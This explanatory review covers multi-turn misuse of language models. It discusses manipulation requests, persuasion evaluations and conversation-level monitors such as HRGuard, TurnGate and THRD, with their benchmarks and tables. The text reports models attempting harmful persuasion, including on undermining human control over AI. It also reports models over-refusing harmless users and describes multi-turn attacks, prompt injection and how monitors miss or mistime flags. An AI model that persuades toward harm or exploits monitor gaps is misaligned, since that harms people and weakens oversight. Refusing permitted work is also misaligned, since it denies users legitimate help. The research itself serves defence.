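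Tan and colleagues point out that the same safeguard can wrongly refuse a victim and help a manipulator. For example, a filter that reacts to words such as "secret" or "controlling" may refuse a victim who describes the abuse plainly, but allow a manipulator's request that sounds like everyday relationship advice. Wrongful refusals are especially harmful here because many victims are ashamed and already find it hard to ask for help.

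### What the rules prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to use its services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities. The policies separately prohibit fraud, scams, impersonation, harassment and the grooming of children. They also ban political campaigning and lobbying. This ban is easier to enforce than the one on manipulation, because it only requires recognising campaign material. Enforcing the ban on manipulation would require knowing whether the user's claims are true and what the user intends. OpenAI monitors for violations, and users who break the rules can lose access.

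OpenAI's rules for its models are in a separate document, the *Model Spec* (2025), which lists targeted or large-scale manipulation among the uses that OpenAI will not allow. OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found these prohibitions unchanged.

The new version of the Model Spec does add guidance on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In Mowshowitz's summary, this guidance is mostly about adapting to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or revealing private information. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the wider revision as a way to improve models' judgement in situations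 their instructions don't cover. Better use of context might help a model notice that several polite requests form a plan to deceive someone, but inferring an aim that a user is hiding is much harder than inferring what a cooperative user wants.

Governments have started to regulate manipulation too. Tan and colleagues cite the EU AI Act, which prohibits certain manipulative, deceptive and exploitative practices that may cause significant harm, and Chinese rules, in force since July 2026, for AI services that offer continuous emotional interaction, such as companionship. The Chinese rules cover emotional manipulation, induced dependence and damage to users' real relationships. They mainly protect the user, so they do less for anyone the user is deceiving.

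A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against developers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average but did worse on the rule against political manipulation.

Developers and critics have disagreed about how much to test for this risk before releasing a model. In April 2025, OpenAI gave persuasion a lower priority in its safety framework and chose to address much of the problem through its terms of service. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher thought the terms of service were a reasonable place for such rules, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

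### Refusals when the harmful aim is stated openly

Testers cannot ethically measure whether a model would succeed in persuading people to commit terrorism, so the research organisation FAR.AI measures attempts instead. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade Eval, in which testers instruct a model to argue for a given statement. Another model plays the person to be convinced, and an automated evaluator decides whether the first model tried to persuade. The statements range from harmless opinions about cake to conspiracy theories and incitement to serious crimes.

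This arrangement has features of both kinds of manipulation. The model addresses its conversation partner directly, but the aim comes from whoever wrote the instructions, much as it would if a political group set up a chatbot to win over voters. Refusing should be easy because the instructions state the aim openly, so the model does not have to infer it from several turns.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) found in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that many leading models readily attempted harmful persuasion when asked. The models almost always refused direct requests for help with a crime, but many of them would try to persuade other people to commit it. Even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of the plainly harmful cases. Refusal training had evidently taught these models to recognise requests for help with a crime much better than requests to persuade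 someone else to commit one.

By February 2026, the developers' models had diverged in how often they attempted persuasion on harmful topics. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On the plainly harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion, while Gemini 3 Pro attempted it in nearly every case, up from 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On conspiracy theories and on undermining human control over AI, even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of the time.

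Gemini 3 Pro attempted harmful persuasion about 90% of the time at its low reasoning setting and about 25% of the time at its high setting. Plainer instructions lowered the 90% rate to 75%, so unusual wording explains only a small part of the failure. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model in the same family, did much better. Scores for successive versions of Gemini Pro had risen and fallen over the previous year without a clear trend, so one version's score was a poor predictor of the next.

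Kowal and colleagues also compared their findings with Google's own report on Gemini 3 Pro. Google found that the model was more inclined to manipulate than earlier ones but saw no evidence that it was more effective. On average, the odds that a participant changed their mind roughly doubled from Gemini 2.5, but the margins of error were so wide that the difference was not statistically significant. Kowal and colleagues think the model probably did become more persuasive. Google's data are consistent with that but too sparse to give it much support.

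Open-weight models seem no more cautious about conspiracy theories. Begmuratov repeated part of the test in a five-week project in early 2026, and all four models attempted persuasion on 85% to 100% of the 100 conspiracy statements.

Newer models have since replaced all three of the leading models from February, and Gemini's erratic results make it risky to assume that the successors behave the same way. But the low rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that developers can train models to refuse open requests of this kind. That training would be less effective against someone who never mentions the harmful aim and only asks for help with the next message.

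### A test with manipulators and victims

Tan and colleagues built HRGuard to monitor multi-turn conversations in which users ask for help with relationships. They tested it on 1,000 scripted conversations of five turns each, in which the later turns ask for increasingly practical help. In 500 of them, the user wants to manipulate someone. In the other 500, the user may be a victim and wants to recognise pressure, set limits or find support. In half of each group, the user states their purpose fairly directly, and in the other half, the user makes the same requests more indirectly.

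A good system has to refuse the manipulators and help the victims, so the researchers measured both. Harmful compliance is the share of manipulator conversations in which the model gave clear help with manipulation. Protective help is the share of victim conversations in which it helped the user recognise danger, set boundaries or find support. A system that refused everyone would score zero on both measures.

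HRGuard has two gates, which can operate separately or together. Before the model answers, Pregate checks all the user's messages so far. Postgate checks each reply in the context of the conversation. For both gates, a language model looks for signs of manipulation, and a formula converts them into a score for the turn, rₜ. For example, emotional pressure adds 2 points, a plan for timed follow-up messages adds 3, and a false identity adds 5. Protective advice subtracts 1 point and an appropriate refusal subtracts 4.

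The gate then updates a running total:

cₜ = max(0, 0.85 · cₜ₋₁ + rₜ)

Each turn keeps 85% of the previous total and adds the new score, and the total can't fall below zero. The gate fires if rₜ reaches 5, if cₜ reaches 6, or if the turn receives a severe label such as financial grooming (building affection to extract money). Certain combinations, including timed follow-ups with emotional pressure, also trigger it immediately. The user then gets a fixed refusal and an offer of help with respectful communication or personal safety, and the gate stays active for the rest of the conversation.

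Suppose every turn scores 2, well below the limit for a single turn:

| Turn | Score for this turn | Carried over | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 6.4 |

The gate fires at the fourth turn, although no single turn scored near 5. The 85% factor gradually reduces the effect of old turns, so one odd remark does not count against a user forever. It also limits how much weak evidence can build up. If every turn scores 1, the total reaches 6 only at the fifteenth turn, and if every turn scores 0.9, it never reaches 6.

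The formula could also flag people with ordinary aims. If the scoring model applies the follow-up label to normal business correspondence, a salesperson who asks about follow-up messages in three consecutive turns would score 3 each time, and the total would reach 7.7. The 1,000 conversations contain only manipulators and possible victims, so we can't tell from them how often HRGuard would interrupt other users.

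### What the two gates achieved

Tan and colleagues ran the conversations on eight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek but none from OpenAI or Anthropic. They compared HRGuard with a general safety prompt, which is a standing instruction to behave responsibly. GPT-4o-mini judged the outcomes. These are the averages across the eight models:

| Protection | Harmful compliance with manipulators | Protective help for victims |
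|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 86.3% |
| Safety prompt | 52.9% | 92.9% |
| Pregate | 13.0% | 85.8% |
| Postgate | 10.1% | 85.9% |
| Safety prompt and Postgate | 4.1% | 92.1% |
| Pregate and Postgate | 0.0% | 86.1% |

The safety prompt stopped only about a third of the harmful help, but it made the models more useful to victims. Adding Postgate kept that benefit and stopped most of the manipulation. With both gates, the judge found no harmful compliance in 4,000 manipulator conversations.

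The averages for the separate gates don't show the large differences between models. Pregate hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B, whose harmful compliance was 74.0% without the gate and 72.6% with it. The other seven models averaged 4.5% with Pregate. Postgate failed completely on Qwen2.5-14B, whose harmful compliance was 79.4% without protection and 79.6% with the gate. The other seven models averaged 0.2% with Postgate.

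Both failures look more like faults in the experiment than weaknesses of those two models. Pregate checks only the user's messages, which were the same for every model, so its decisions should barely have changed between models. The Postgate failure disappeared when Tan and colleagues added the safety prompt or Pregate. Two other judges counted many more refusals for Qwen2.5-14B with Postgate than without it, so the gate must have fired in the versions they scored. Even if the cause was only a software error, a provider using such a system would have to monitor how often its gate fires, because a gate that has stopped working produces no errors.

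Three general-purpose guard models did much worse than HRGuard. The researchers tested them on four of the eight models and counted harmful help across all conversations, including the half that came from victims, which rarely produced harmful help. The average rate was 41.2% without a guard, 40.2% with ShieldGemma, 38.8% with Qwen3Guard and 26.8% with LlamaGuard, compared with 2.0% with Postgate. The general-purpose guards check each turn separately for broad categories such as violence or hate, and polite advice about when to text someone fits none of them.

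The comparison still favours HRGuard. GPT-4o-mini supplied the scores for its gates and also judged the final conversations, using much the same list of manipulative tactics. Part of HRGuard's success is therefore GPT-4o-mini agreeing with itself. Tan and colleagues had three more models judge the results, leaving out each judge's own conversations. These figures again cover manipulators and victims together:

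| Judge | Harmful help without protection | With Postgate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.4% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 34.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.9% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.2% | 70.4% |

Scores from GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-v4-flash and Qwen2.5-7B all showed a large reduction in harmful help, though their estimates of the rate without the gate differed by a factor of more than four. Llama-3.2-3B's scores showed more harm with the gate, even though it also labelled more responses as refusals, so it was probably misclassifying refusals as harmful help. DeepSeek's results for one model, Gemma, match GPT-4o-mini's to the last decimal, which looks like a copying error. Excluding Gemma changes DeepSeek's averages little, to 31.6% without the gate and 0.1% with it.

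Two people also labelled 160 conversations. They agreed with each other on 88.8% of the judgements about harmful help, and GPT-4o-mini matched their labels for refusals about 92% of the time. It matched their labels for protective help only 65% of the time, mostly because it was stricter. The reduction from HRGuard is large enough that much of this disagreement would not cancel it out, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

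Checking replies has an advantage when users state their purpose indirectly. With the safety prompt alone, DeepSeek-v4-flash helped 9.6% of the manipulators who stated their purpose directly and 37.2% of those who were vaguer. Pregate let through none of the direct requests to Qwen2.5-7B but 11.6% of the indirect ones. Postgate stayed at or close to zero for both versions on all four models in this comparison. Even when a user describes an aim vaguely, a useful reply has to contain the actual message or plan, so the check has something more definite to assess.

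### Whether the running total made a difference

The running total is supposed to catch conversations in which no single turn looks serious. To find out whether it does, Tan and colleagues compared different parts of the rule on four models. These are the shares of all conversations in which Postgate fired on two of them:

| Rule | Llama-3.2-3B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|
| Severe labels and combinations only | 45.5% | 43.7% |
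| Single-turn score only | 49.5% | 46.3% |
| Running total only | 49.5% | 46.3% |
| Full rule | 49.5% | 46.3% |

Since half the conversations come from manipulators, 49.5% means the gate caught nearly all of them. But the single-turn score did just as well as the full rule. Manipulators typically scored around 13 to 15, far above the limit of 5, and Postgate usually fired by the second turn. The slow build-up in the worked example hardly ever occurred in the test, so the results don't show whether the running total would catch it.

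Many of these conversations therefore don't seem to be true multi-step requests. The single-turn rule isn't quite a per-request check either, because the scoring model was given the earlier conversation when it scored each reply. HRGuard's advantage over the general guards could come from that context, from its more specific list of tactics, or from both. To tell which, researchers would need to run the same scoring model without the history, and test it on conversations where every turn scores low.

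### When the system does not know who is asking

In the main experiments, HRGuard also had labels that no provider has, identifying the user in each conversation as a manipulator or a victim. Its gates skipped the victims, so they could not have wrongly blocked one, however similar the victims' requests were to the manipulators'.

Tan and colleagues then applied the rule to everyone on two of the models. HRGuard caught as many manipulators as before, but it wrongly blocked 38 of 500 victims (7.6%) on Llama-3.2-3B and 26 of 500 (5.2%) on DeepSeek-v4-pro. The score for protective help stayed above 99%, but only because the researchers counted every blocked conversation as protective.

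These error rates are lower than one would expect for two such similar roles, probably because the scripts make the roles fairly easy to tell apart. The victims tend to express worry or ask about warning signs, even in the indirect versions. Real victims may not yet think of themselves as victims, and might ask only how to keep a partner from getting angry or how to explain to friends why they have stopped visiting. The scripts also do not test cases where a manipulator claims to be the one under pressure.

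A provider could make mistakes less harmful by changing what happens when the gate activates. HRGuard replies with a fixed message that it cannot help plan manipulation or coercion, which a frightened person could easily take as an accusation. The message offers safety advice, but the gate stays active for the rest of the conversation, so a victim may have to start a new one to get that advice. When the user's role is unclear, the model could instead decline to write the requested text and explain how to recognise coercion and where to find help, which would support a victim while giving a manipulator little they could use.

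## Monitors that judge the whole conversation

HRGuard is a conversation-level monitor, a separate system that judges the whole conversation so far. Other research groups have built such monitors for chemistry, cybersecurity and the misuse of AI agents. Nearly all of them work on text, but the one Leng and colleagues built for picture stories controls an image generator.

### What a monitor receives, when it judges and how it scores

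Pramod and colleagues, from the University of Oxford, describe a monitor by three choices:

- **The view** is the part of the conversation that the monitor receives.
- **The cadence** is how often it gives a judgement, for instance after every message or only before each reply.
- **The scoring function** turns the view into a number, such as a suspicion rating from 1 to 10.

The provider then sets a threshold, and the monitor flags the conversation the first time its score reaches it. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also stops more harmless users.

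One poor design choice can make a monitor ineffective even if the others are good. A monitor that runs only at the end of a conversation may identify misuse perfectly but can't prevent it. A monitor that receives the whole conversation at every turn will still miss multi-step requests if it scores only whether the latest reply is harmful by itself.

### Requests, delivered replies and drafts

The simplest way for a monitor to cover several turns is to read the list of the user's requests. Chen and colleagues took this approach in 2025 with a "sequential monitor". At each new request, it estimates the probability that all the requests so far serve a harmful aim, without access to the model's replies. Chen and colleagues tested it on their dataset DecomposedHarm. According to Pramod and colleagues, the dataset contains harmful tasks for AI agents, split into ordinary-looking steps that people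 had checked, along with harmless multi-step tasks.

Requests can be enough when they largely determine the output, as the prompts for a picture story do.

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that monitors reading only the user's requests are less reliable when the user is collecting information. Suppose two people send the same four requests. One receives general explanations and the other full technical details. Only the second person has what they need to cause harm, but the monitor must treat both conversations alike, so it will either stop the safe one or allow the dangerous one.

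A monitor can check replies before or after the user receives them. Shen and colleagues' monitor, TurnGate, checks each draft and can withhold it. In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) check a reply only after delivery and use the result to raise the risk score of the next request. This avoids delaying replies, and they argue that a single partly helpful reply rarely completes the harm. When one does, the check comes too late to prevent it. The method would therefore work poorly for an image generator, where one picture can be the whole harm.

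On two small text models, THRD cut the unsafe output rate under two automated multi-turn attacks from between 73% and 100% to between 0.2% and 4.0%. In more than 70% of the attacks, it first refused at the second turn or later, so the first request alone was usually not enough for it to detect the attack. Once THRD refuses a request, it also refuses every later one in the conversation. Over-refusal rose by only 2.8 percentage points on both models, but the researchers tested this with single prompts, so the result doesn't measure how often this rule would shut down a long, harmless conversation.

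### TurnGate and the closure turn

TurnGate looks for the earliest turn at which delivering the reply would make the conversation sufficient for harm. Shen and colleagues call this the closure turn. For a harmful aim g, they define it as

t* = the smallest t for which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1.

Here xₜ contains the conversation so far, the latest request and the draft reply. Suff equals 1 if this information would let a capable person achieve g, and 0 otherwise. A harmless conversation has no closure turn.

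Suppose someone needs four pieces of information and gets one per turn. The closure turn is then the fourth. A monitor that blocks that reply leaves them one piece short, and blocking the fifth would be too late. Blocking the second would also prevent the harm, but at that point the conversation might look exactly like a chemistry student's, so the monitor would block students too.

The definition suits subjects where harm depends on gathering information, which is why Shen and colleagues chose chemistry and cybersecurity. They acknowledge that the closure turn also depends on what the user already knows, since someone who starts with three of the pieces needs only one more. A closure turn would be harder to find in a manipulation campaign, where every message may do some damage. For repeated edits to one picture, the closure turn would be the edit that produces a prohibited version.

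In use, TurnGate is not given g and has to judge from the conversation alone. To train and test it, the researchers built 16,000 text conversations, half of them harmful. For the harmful half, an automated attacker pursued 400 aims, adapting its questions to a commercial model's answers until a judging model rated the attacker's information sufficient for the aim. The researchers used that turn as the label, and another model checked that the information was sufficient at that turn but not one turn earlier.

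The 8,000 harmless conversations came from 400 legitimate aims in the same two subjects and used much of the same technical vocabulary. A monitor that reacts to alarming words would therefore stop harmful and harmless conversations alike. But the harmless users seek different information from the harmful ones, so the data do not include the hardest case, in which a lawful user and a harmful one have the same conversation.

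Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, first on the labelled turns and then with reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for letting replies through before closure and for blocking at closure. They penalised it for missing the closure turn, blocking too early or blocking a harmless conversation.

### Missing nearly everything or stopping nearly everyone

The test set contained conversations about 60 harmful and 60 harmless aims that were absent from the training data. These are the results for TurnGate and some of its rivals:

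| Monitor | Harmless conversations left alone | Harmful: blocked at closure | Harmful: blocked earlier | Harmful: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| General monitor, GPT-5.2 | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| Intention Analysis, GPT-5.2 | 75.2% | 20.3% | 17.4% | 62.3% |
| Intention Analysis, GPT-OSS-120B | 2.3% | 31.7% | 63.8% | 4.5% |
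| Qwen3-4B, one label per conversation | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, one label per turn | 93.0% | 16.3% | 9.8% | 73.8% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

Llama Guard 3 blocked almost no harmless conversations, but it missed 99.8% of the harmful ones. Intention Analysis, in which a model first describes the user's purpose and then classifies that description, missed only 4.5% of harmful conversations when it ran on GPT-OSS-120B. However, it blocked 97.7% of the harmless conversations, slightly more than the 95.5% of harmful ones it blocked. Neither monitor reliably distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones, and seeing this requires measuring both wrongful blocks and misses.

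TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the harmful conversations and 16.6% of the harmless ones, the best balance in the comparison. One in six harmless conversations would be far too many for a public chatbot to stop, although the rate should be lower in ordinary traffic.

Half of TurnGate's correct blocks came before the closure turn. Judging by the partial credit Shen and colleagues give for early blocks, these came, on average, slightly less than halfway to closure. The early blocks still prevented the harm, so the wrongful blocks are a better measure of the downside of TurnGate's caution.

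The general monitor also received the full conversation and the draft reply, yet it missed nearly twice as many harmful conversations as the sequential monitor, which received only the requests. Both ran on GPT-5.2. The general monitor had to decide whether the latest exchange produced harmful content, while the sequential monitor had to judge what all the requests could achieve together. Receiving the replies evidently helps little if the monitor assesses them one at a time. Shen and colleagues gave the replies to every model they trained, so the results don't show how much the replies help TurnGate.

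Training a monitor with a label for each turn beat training with one label per conversation only when the training gave extra weight to the most consequential decisions. The researchers say that turn labels did better "across the board", but their own table shows that plain training on turn labels scored 0.361 on their main combined measure, compared with 0.568 for conversation labels, because the resulting monitor rarely blocked anything. The extra weighting cut the share of missed conversations to 37.9%, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 17.7%.

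An attacker who could react to blocks did much better than the fixed test suggests. With five attempts per aim, they succeeded against TurnGate 26% of the time. With 25, the rate approached 68%, compared with about 77% against Intention Analysis. TurnGate made attacks slower and more conspicuous, but an attacker who kept trying usually still succeeded.

It also transferred poorly between subjects. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of the harmful cybersecurity conversations, while one trained on cybersecurity missed 20.8%. On harmful chemistry conversations, the version trained on cybersecurity missed 41.2%, compared with 11.8% for the one trained on chemistry. A provider that wanted to detect manipulation or requests for sexual images would almost certainly need training data on those subjects.

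Monitors specialised by subject may work better than a combined one. When Shen and colleagues trained and tested a separate TurnGate for each subject, the two versions wrongly blocked an average of about 5% of harmless conversations and missed about 16% of harmful ones. The combined version missed about as many harmful conversations but wrongly blocked more than three times as many harmless ones. However, a provider would have to identify a conversation's subject before choosing a specialised monitor, and the subject can change partway through.

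### Credit only for a flag at the right time

Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether monitors flag harm at the right moment. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents using tools such as email and web search:

| Type of transcript | Number |
|---|---|
| Tasks from DecomposedHarm, half harmful and half harmless | 1,165 |
| The harmful tasks again, with unrelated harmless requests inserted | 582 |
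| Harmful tasks in which the agent refuses partway through | 1,644 |
| Prompt injection | 2,828 |

In a prompt injection, the harmful instruction comes from material the agent retrieves, such as an email, and the user may not know about it. The transcripts contain no images, and no agent took any real action. One model, Gemma 4, wrote most of the agents' messages and simulated the tools.

For each harmful transcript, the researchers mark a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it makes the tool call that achieves the overall aim. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. In one transcript of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a flag at message 14 is too early and one at message 71 is too late. In the multi-step tasks, the median window is 10 messages long.

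Most earlier evaluations ignore where in a conversation the monitor raises a flag. A common measure is AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

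A monitor can have a high AUC and poor timing because its score for a transcript is the highest score it gave to any message, wherever that message appears. Suppose harmless transcripts never score above 5 and the threshold is 6. Two monitors score the same harmful transcript, in which the harm window covers messages 4 and 5:

| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
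| Monitor B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

Monitors A and B both give the transcript a top score of 9, so they separate it perfectly from the harmless ones. But A first reaches the threshold at message 2, before the agent has done anything harmful, and B reaches it at message 4. Over many transcripts like this one, both would have an AUC of 1, but only B would get credit for timing.

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. The table gives results for five of them, all running on Gemma 4. For the middle two columns, the thresholds allowed monitors to wrongly flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

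| What the monitor receives and judges | AUC, multi-step tasks | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag in the harm window | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message; the agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 |
| Whole conversation; the aim of all the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 |
| Whole conversation; the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 |
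| Quotations selected from the conversation; the agent's behaviour | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 |
| User messages and tool results; the probability of a harmful aim | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% | 0.511 |

Conversation history clearly helped. On all nine models that ran both versions, the monitor that judged all the tasks together separated harmful from harmless tasks better than the one that received only the latest message. But even with an AUC of about 0.95, a monitor timed its first flag well in at most half of the harmful tasks. Almost all the badly timed flags were early.

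The timing results are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best threshold using the same transcripts they tested on. When they fixed thresholds in advance, the share of first flags inside the window fell by an average of 12 percentage points on Gemma 4. For the monitor that judged the agent's latest action, the share fell from 43.3% to 21.4%.

### Whether an early flag is a mistake

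Some of the early flags count as early only because the benchmark's window always opens with a message from the agent. The monitor that judges all the tasks together also scores user messages, and it often flagged the request immediately before the agent's first harmful message. The benchmark gives no credit for flagging that request, although it would be an excellent moment to intervene. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the monitor's scores for the agent's messages, the share of well-timed flags rose from 16.6% to 41.0%.

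They also examined 21 of the remaining early flags. Eighteen marked preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message that the agent had not yet sent. In two cases, the agent was already doing something harmful, so the label probably came too late. Only one flag had no good reason behind it.

If a flag ends the conversation, stopping a harmful task during preparation is hardly a failure, as long as the monitor doesn't stop harmless ones. An early flag is less useful when a person has to review it, because the reviewer may find only a draft or a web search and dismiss the case. A provider that sends flags to human reviewers therefore needs to measure the harm window, but this measure understates how well a monitor prevents harm by blocking.

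The monitors had a clearer weakness on transcripts that end in a refusal. On Gemma 4, the monitor that judged all the tasks together flagged about 95% of these transcripts, even when the agent refused at the first harmful step. It gave the refusal an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10, apparently because an agent that explains why a plan looks like fraud confirms that it does. Monitors that judged the agent's action hardly ever flagged the refusal, but on most models they had already flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts at an earlier step.

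Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm. A provider might still want to know that a user was pursuing a harmful aim, but it should record the case as an attempt the model declined.

The choice of what to score mattered even more for prompt injection. Every prompt-injection transcript contains a malicious instruction, including the harmless ones, in which the agent ignores it. A monitor that scores the content of the conversation reacts to the instruction whether or not the agent follows it, and its AUC of 0.521 is close to chance. Asking the monitor about the agent's latest action instead raised the AUC to 0.985 and lowered it by only 0.008 on multi-step tasks.

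Some practical problems remain. A false-positive rate of 10% is very high for a public service. With false positives limited to 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and task type on Gemma 4 had no usable threshold, because too many harmless transcripts received the top score. Language models also chose where the windows open in the multi-step tasks, and when a model from another company labelled 40 of the transcripts, it picked the same message in 27.

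A monitor can also stop working without any visible error. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 used its whole output allowance on reasoning before giving a score, so the software recorded the lowest possible score. One monitor's AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, and the number of different scores it gave fell from 303 to 10. A provider could track the number of different scores in live traffic without knowing which conversations are harmful.

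### The same monitor on easier and harder controls

The last row of the table is a version of the DecomposedHarm monitor. Pramod and colleagues kept its original instructions but also let it see tool results. It flagged 94.4% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flagged at most 10% of the harmless ones. The sequential monitor from the same work did far worse in the test by Shen and colleagues, even when it ran on the stronger GPT-5.2. It stopped 58.8% of the harmful conversations and 35.2% of the harmless ones.

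The harmless examples probably explain much of this difference. Those in DecomposedHarm are ordinary multi-step tasks, while Shen and colleagues chose conversations that sound like the harmful ones. Their harmful conversations also came from an attacker that adapted to the model's answers. The threshold matters too, since Shen and colleagues kept it at a probability of 0.5 and Pramod and colleagues adjusted it to the data.

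Thresholds may also partly explain why two versions of Llama Guard performed so differently. Shen and colleagues used version 3's standard verdict of safe or unsafe, and it missed 99.8% of the harmful conversations. Pramod and colleagues set their own threshold on the probability that version 4 assigned to "unsafe", and it flagged 83.4% of the harmful multi-step tasks, with false positives again limited to 10%. The versions and the test data differ, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the threshold, but a provider should try adjusting a guard model's threshold before concluding that the model detects nothing.

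Chen and colleagues found that inserting unrelated harmless requests between the steps made a harmful task harder to recognise. But in the Oxford benchmark, the insertions lowered the detection rate for harmful tasks by only one to five percentage points. A monitor that receives the whole conversation can still find the relevant steps when other requests separate them.

### Conversations that include a picture

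Two benchmarks cover conversations in which the user supplies a picture and the model answers in text. Neither tests image generation.

Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMT*, tested 17 models on 2,000 harmful requests, each with a picture. They presented every request by itself and as the basis of conversations with two, four, six and eight turns. These are the unsafe output rates for four of the models, with the average for all 17:

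| Model | Single request | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-90B | 10.7% | 19.1% | 30.2% | 35.3% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 32.2% | 33.9% | 36.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 35.8% | 46.8% | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 41.4% | 42.4% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Average of all 17 | 19.0% | 33.2% | 43.7% | 44.7% | 49.1% |

Every model had a higher rate at eight turns than on the single request. Most of the increase came within the first four turns, and five models did slightly better at six turns than at four. Some requests succeeded at two and eight turns but failed at four and six, so a developer who tests only one length will miss some requests that succeed at other lengths.

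As the conversations got longer, they also gave a model more examples of an assistant cooperating, because Zhu and colleagues had other models write them using known methods of getting around safeguards and then edited out refusals. The study also defined unsafe output broadly, counting financial advice without a warning that the model is not a professional. Every model's rate exceeded 65% in that category. All the models are now old, so the upward trend matters more than the exact rates.

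The researchers also built a "dialogue safety moderator", which reminds the main model of the rules instead of blocking it. A small model, trained on 7,000 examples from the benchmark, receives the picture and the conversation, predicts the user's underlying aim and assigns the request to a category. The software then adds the predicted aim and that category's rules to the main model's standing instructions.

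The moderator reduced unsafe replies from most of the open models tested, and by more than LlavaGuard, a guard model trained on single questions. It did little for the two LLaVA-NeXT models. The moderator can only help a model that follows instructions well, but some models followed them too strictly, and two Llama models in particular began to refuse too much. The moderator helped most with professional advice, where the model needed only a reminder to state its limits, so its success there is weaker evidence that it would work against more serious misuse.

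SafeMT contains only harmful requests. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MTMCS-Bench*, pair each unsafe conversation with a safe one about the same picture. Every conversation has three user turns, and the pairs come in two forms:

| Form | Unsafe version | Safe version |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | A, B, then a harmful C | A, B, then a harmless C |
| Context switch | A harmful A, then B and C | A harmless A, then much the same B and C |

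In the context-switch pairs, the later questions are ordinary on their own, and only the first turn shows whether the answers would serve a harmful aim. A model that always helps or always refuses therefore can't do well on both the safe and unsafe versions.

Liu and colleagues tested 15 models. Another model rated their replies from 1 to 5, for safety in the unsafe conversations and for helpfulness in the safe ones. These are the results for four of them:

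| Model | Escalation: safety | Escalation: helpfulness | Context switch: safety | Context switch: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.40 | 3.82 | 4.50 | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.32 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.45 | 3.55 | 2.85 | 3.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.42 | 3.59 | 2.87 | 3.65 |

Harmful aims were harder to recognise when they emerged gradually than when the user stated them at the start. When asked to pick the user's purpose from four options, GPT-5.2 identified 74.8% of the gradual aims and 94.3% of the stated ones. Qwen3-VL-8B identified 49.0% and 76.2%, respectively. In the context-switch conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 96.0% of the harmful aims but only 73.0% of the harmless ones. The paired design shows this gap, which fits the model's low helpfulness score in those conversations and seems to reflect too much suspicion.

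Recognising an aim early did not guarantee a safe reply later. Six of the 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and several open models, scored lower on safety in the context-switch conversations than in the escalating ones.

The researchers then added five existing safeguards to Qwen3-VL-8B, one at a time, and none improved every measure. Defensive Prompt Patch, a set of standing safety instructions, worked best. It raised the safety score from 2.42 to 3.74 for escalation and from 2.87 to 4.05 for context switches, with almost no loss of helpfulness. But with it, the model identified 54.0% of the harmful aims in the context-switch conversations, down from 76.2%.

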